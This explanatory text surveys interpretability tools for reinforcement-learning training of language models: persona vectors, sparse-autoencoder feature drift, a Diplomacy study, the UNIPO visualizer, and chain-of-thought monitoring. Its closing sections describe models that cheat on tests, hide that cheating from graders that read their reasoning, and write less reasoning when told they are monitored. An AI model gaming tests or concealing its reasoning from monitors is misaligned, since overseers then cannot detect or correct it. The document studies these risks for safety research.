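Explanations of preference data cover what the policy might learn. Developers can see what it actually learns by tracking its activations as it processes text, because some directions in these activations correspond to recognisable traits. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions that a system finds automatically from a description of a personality trait. Developers can monitor how far the policy moves along a persona vector, or push it back.

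Developers can also use the vector to prevent a change. Suppose the training texts would move a model three units towards flattery. If developers add those three units to its activations during fine-tuning, the model can match the texts without learning to flatter. They remove the addition after training. The textbook describes this for fine-tuning on a given set of data, not for reinforcement learning. Someone also has to name the trait in advance.

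A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody has named, but training a new one for every checkpoint causes the same trouble as fitting a new tree each time. Feature 12 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with feature 12 at the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore train a single autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its checkpoints. For each feature they calculate

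drift = average activation at the end of training − average activation at the start

They applied this to 13 checkpoints of a small language model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

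To test whether these features mattered, the researchers added the strengthened directions to the original model's activations without training it:

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | Original model with added directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

Random directions did not have this effect. Scores changed much less when the researchers counted correct answers in any format. This is good evidence that the model had mainly learned to present answers in a form the grader could recognise. Another 2,000 training steps did improve its mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

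A developer who saw only the rising reward might have thought the model had become much better at mathematics early in training. Scoring answers with and without the format requirement would also have revealed this mistake, without any analysis of activations. The autoencoder needs data from all the checkpoints, so in this form it can explain a run only after the run has finished. Du and colleagues used it to study the training, not to decide how to change the training.

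### Readable features that don't help the reader

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of a training run are useful to people. They used reinforcement learning to train a large language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate with and betray each other. One game produces about 50,000 tokens of text, so even a few games take a long time to read.

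The researchers looked for changes during training in two ways. First, a language model summarised the games, then each batch of games, and finally proposed what had changed. Second, they ran the games through a sparse autoencoder from a different model and looked for features that became more or less common. A language model then grouped related features into broader descriptions, such as "asks questions to gather strategic intelligence". These features describe the policy's written output rather than its internal workings.

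Three experts rated both the summaries' proposals and the grouped features highly. The researchers then gave language models two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. Seeing a description significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 grouped features, 9 of 20 single features, and only 3 of the summaries' 14 proposals. The test favoured the descriptions somewhat, because one excerpt in each pair came from examples in which the feature was active.

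People benefited less. In a second study with human participants, only some of the features helped with the task, and most of the summaries' proposals did not. Yan and colleagues warn that even features that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless". A developer who chose a display by the experts' ratings could therefore pick one that makes judgements about training less accurate.

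The researchers also used their findings to rewrite the instructions of an agent that had not been trained on the game, and its score rose by 14.2 percent. This shows that some of the findings were useful, although the researchers used them to change a prompt rather than the training.

### From a training curve to a single token

*UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that shows how a reinforcement-learning algorithm turns rewards into updates. It has three linked views. The first shows a whole run as a circular chart of measures such as reward and response length. Clicking a training step opens its prompts and responses, with tokens in green if the update will make them more likely and pink if less likely. Clicking a token opens the formula, filled in with that token's numbers.

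One of the five algorithms covered is GRPO, which Du and colleagues and Yan and colleagues also used. It generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with each other. In simplified form:

advantage of a response = its reward − average reward of the group

objective for a token = importance ratio × advantage

The importance ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

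Cho and colleagues illustrate the tool with step 242 of a run on mathematics problems. In one prompt, the model must find the larger of two numbers that differ by 3 and add up to 31. Every response gives the right answer, 17, and earns the full reward of 1. The average reward is therefore also 1, so all the advantages are 0 and the tool shows the tokens in white. The model learns nothing from this prompt, for the same reason that praise is no longer useful in MacGlashan and colleagues' account once a robot always takes the right corridor. A developer who noticed many such prompts could replace them with harder ones or switch to DAPO, an algorithm that skips them.

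The colours are easy to misread because GRPO gives a whole response one advantage. If a solution contains nine correct steps and one mistake, the algorithm discourages all ten, so a pink token may be part of a correct step. To find out which responses caused a change in behaviour, developers would need data attribution, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies to language models trained with PPO.

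UNIPO reads the records of a training run. Keeping these records added less than 1 percent to the computation in the researchers' own runs. The tool's usefulness is untested. The paper describes a professor who teaches with it and a researcher who uses it to choose an algorithm, but both are hypothetical, and no real developer changed a training run because of the tool.

### The model's written reasoning

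Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is appealing as an explanation for a teacher because it is in ordinary language and comes with every response. But the policy produces the reasoning as well as the answer, so training can change the reasoning too.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and a grader takes away the reward if the reasoning mentions cheating. Three responses might then earn the following:

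| Response | Reward if the grader reads the reasoning | Advantage | Reward if it doesn't | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

Training with a grader that reads the model's reasoning favours cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the grader doesn't read the reasoning, training still rewards cheating but doesn't reward hiding it, so a developer who reads the reasoning can find the problem and repair the tests.

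OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 follow this logic. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend withholding a model's reasoning from automated graders and having graders penalise attempts to exploit the tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company checks during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

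Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not entirely remove the pressure for that reasoning to look harmless. If developers keep adjusting the training until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model whose reasoning only looks harmless. This pressure should be weaker than a direct reward, because it acts through a few decisions by developers rather than through every response.

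Reasoning can also become less informative in other ways. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models could seldom change how they reasoned when instructed to, and that reinforcement learning with checked answers made them worse at it. OpenAI took this as a good sign. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported that by September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could change how it reasoned far more often than its predecessors, and that it sometimes wrote less of its reasoning when told that somebody was monitoring it.

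OpenAI is therefore also looking into monitoring activations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 plan to bring in researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who can change the training, but the plan includes no results yet.
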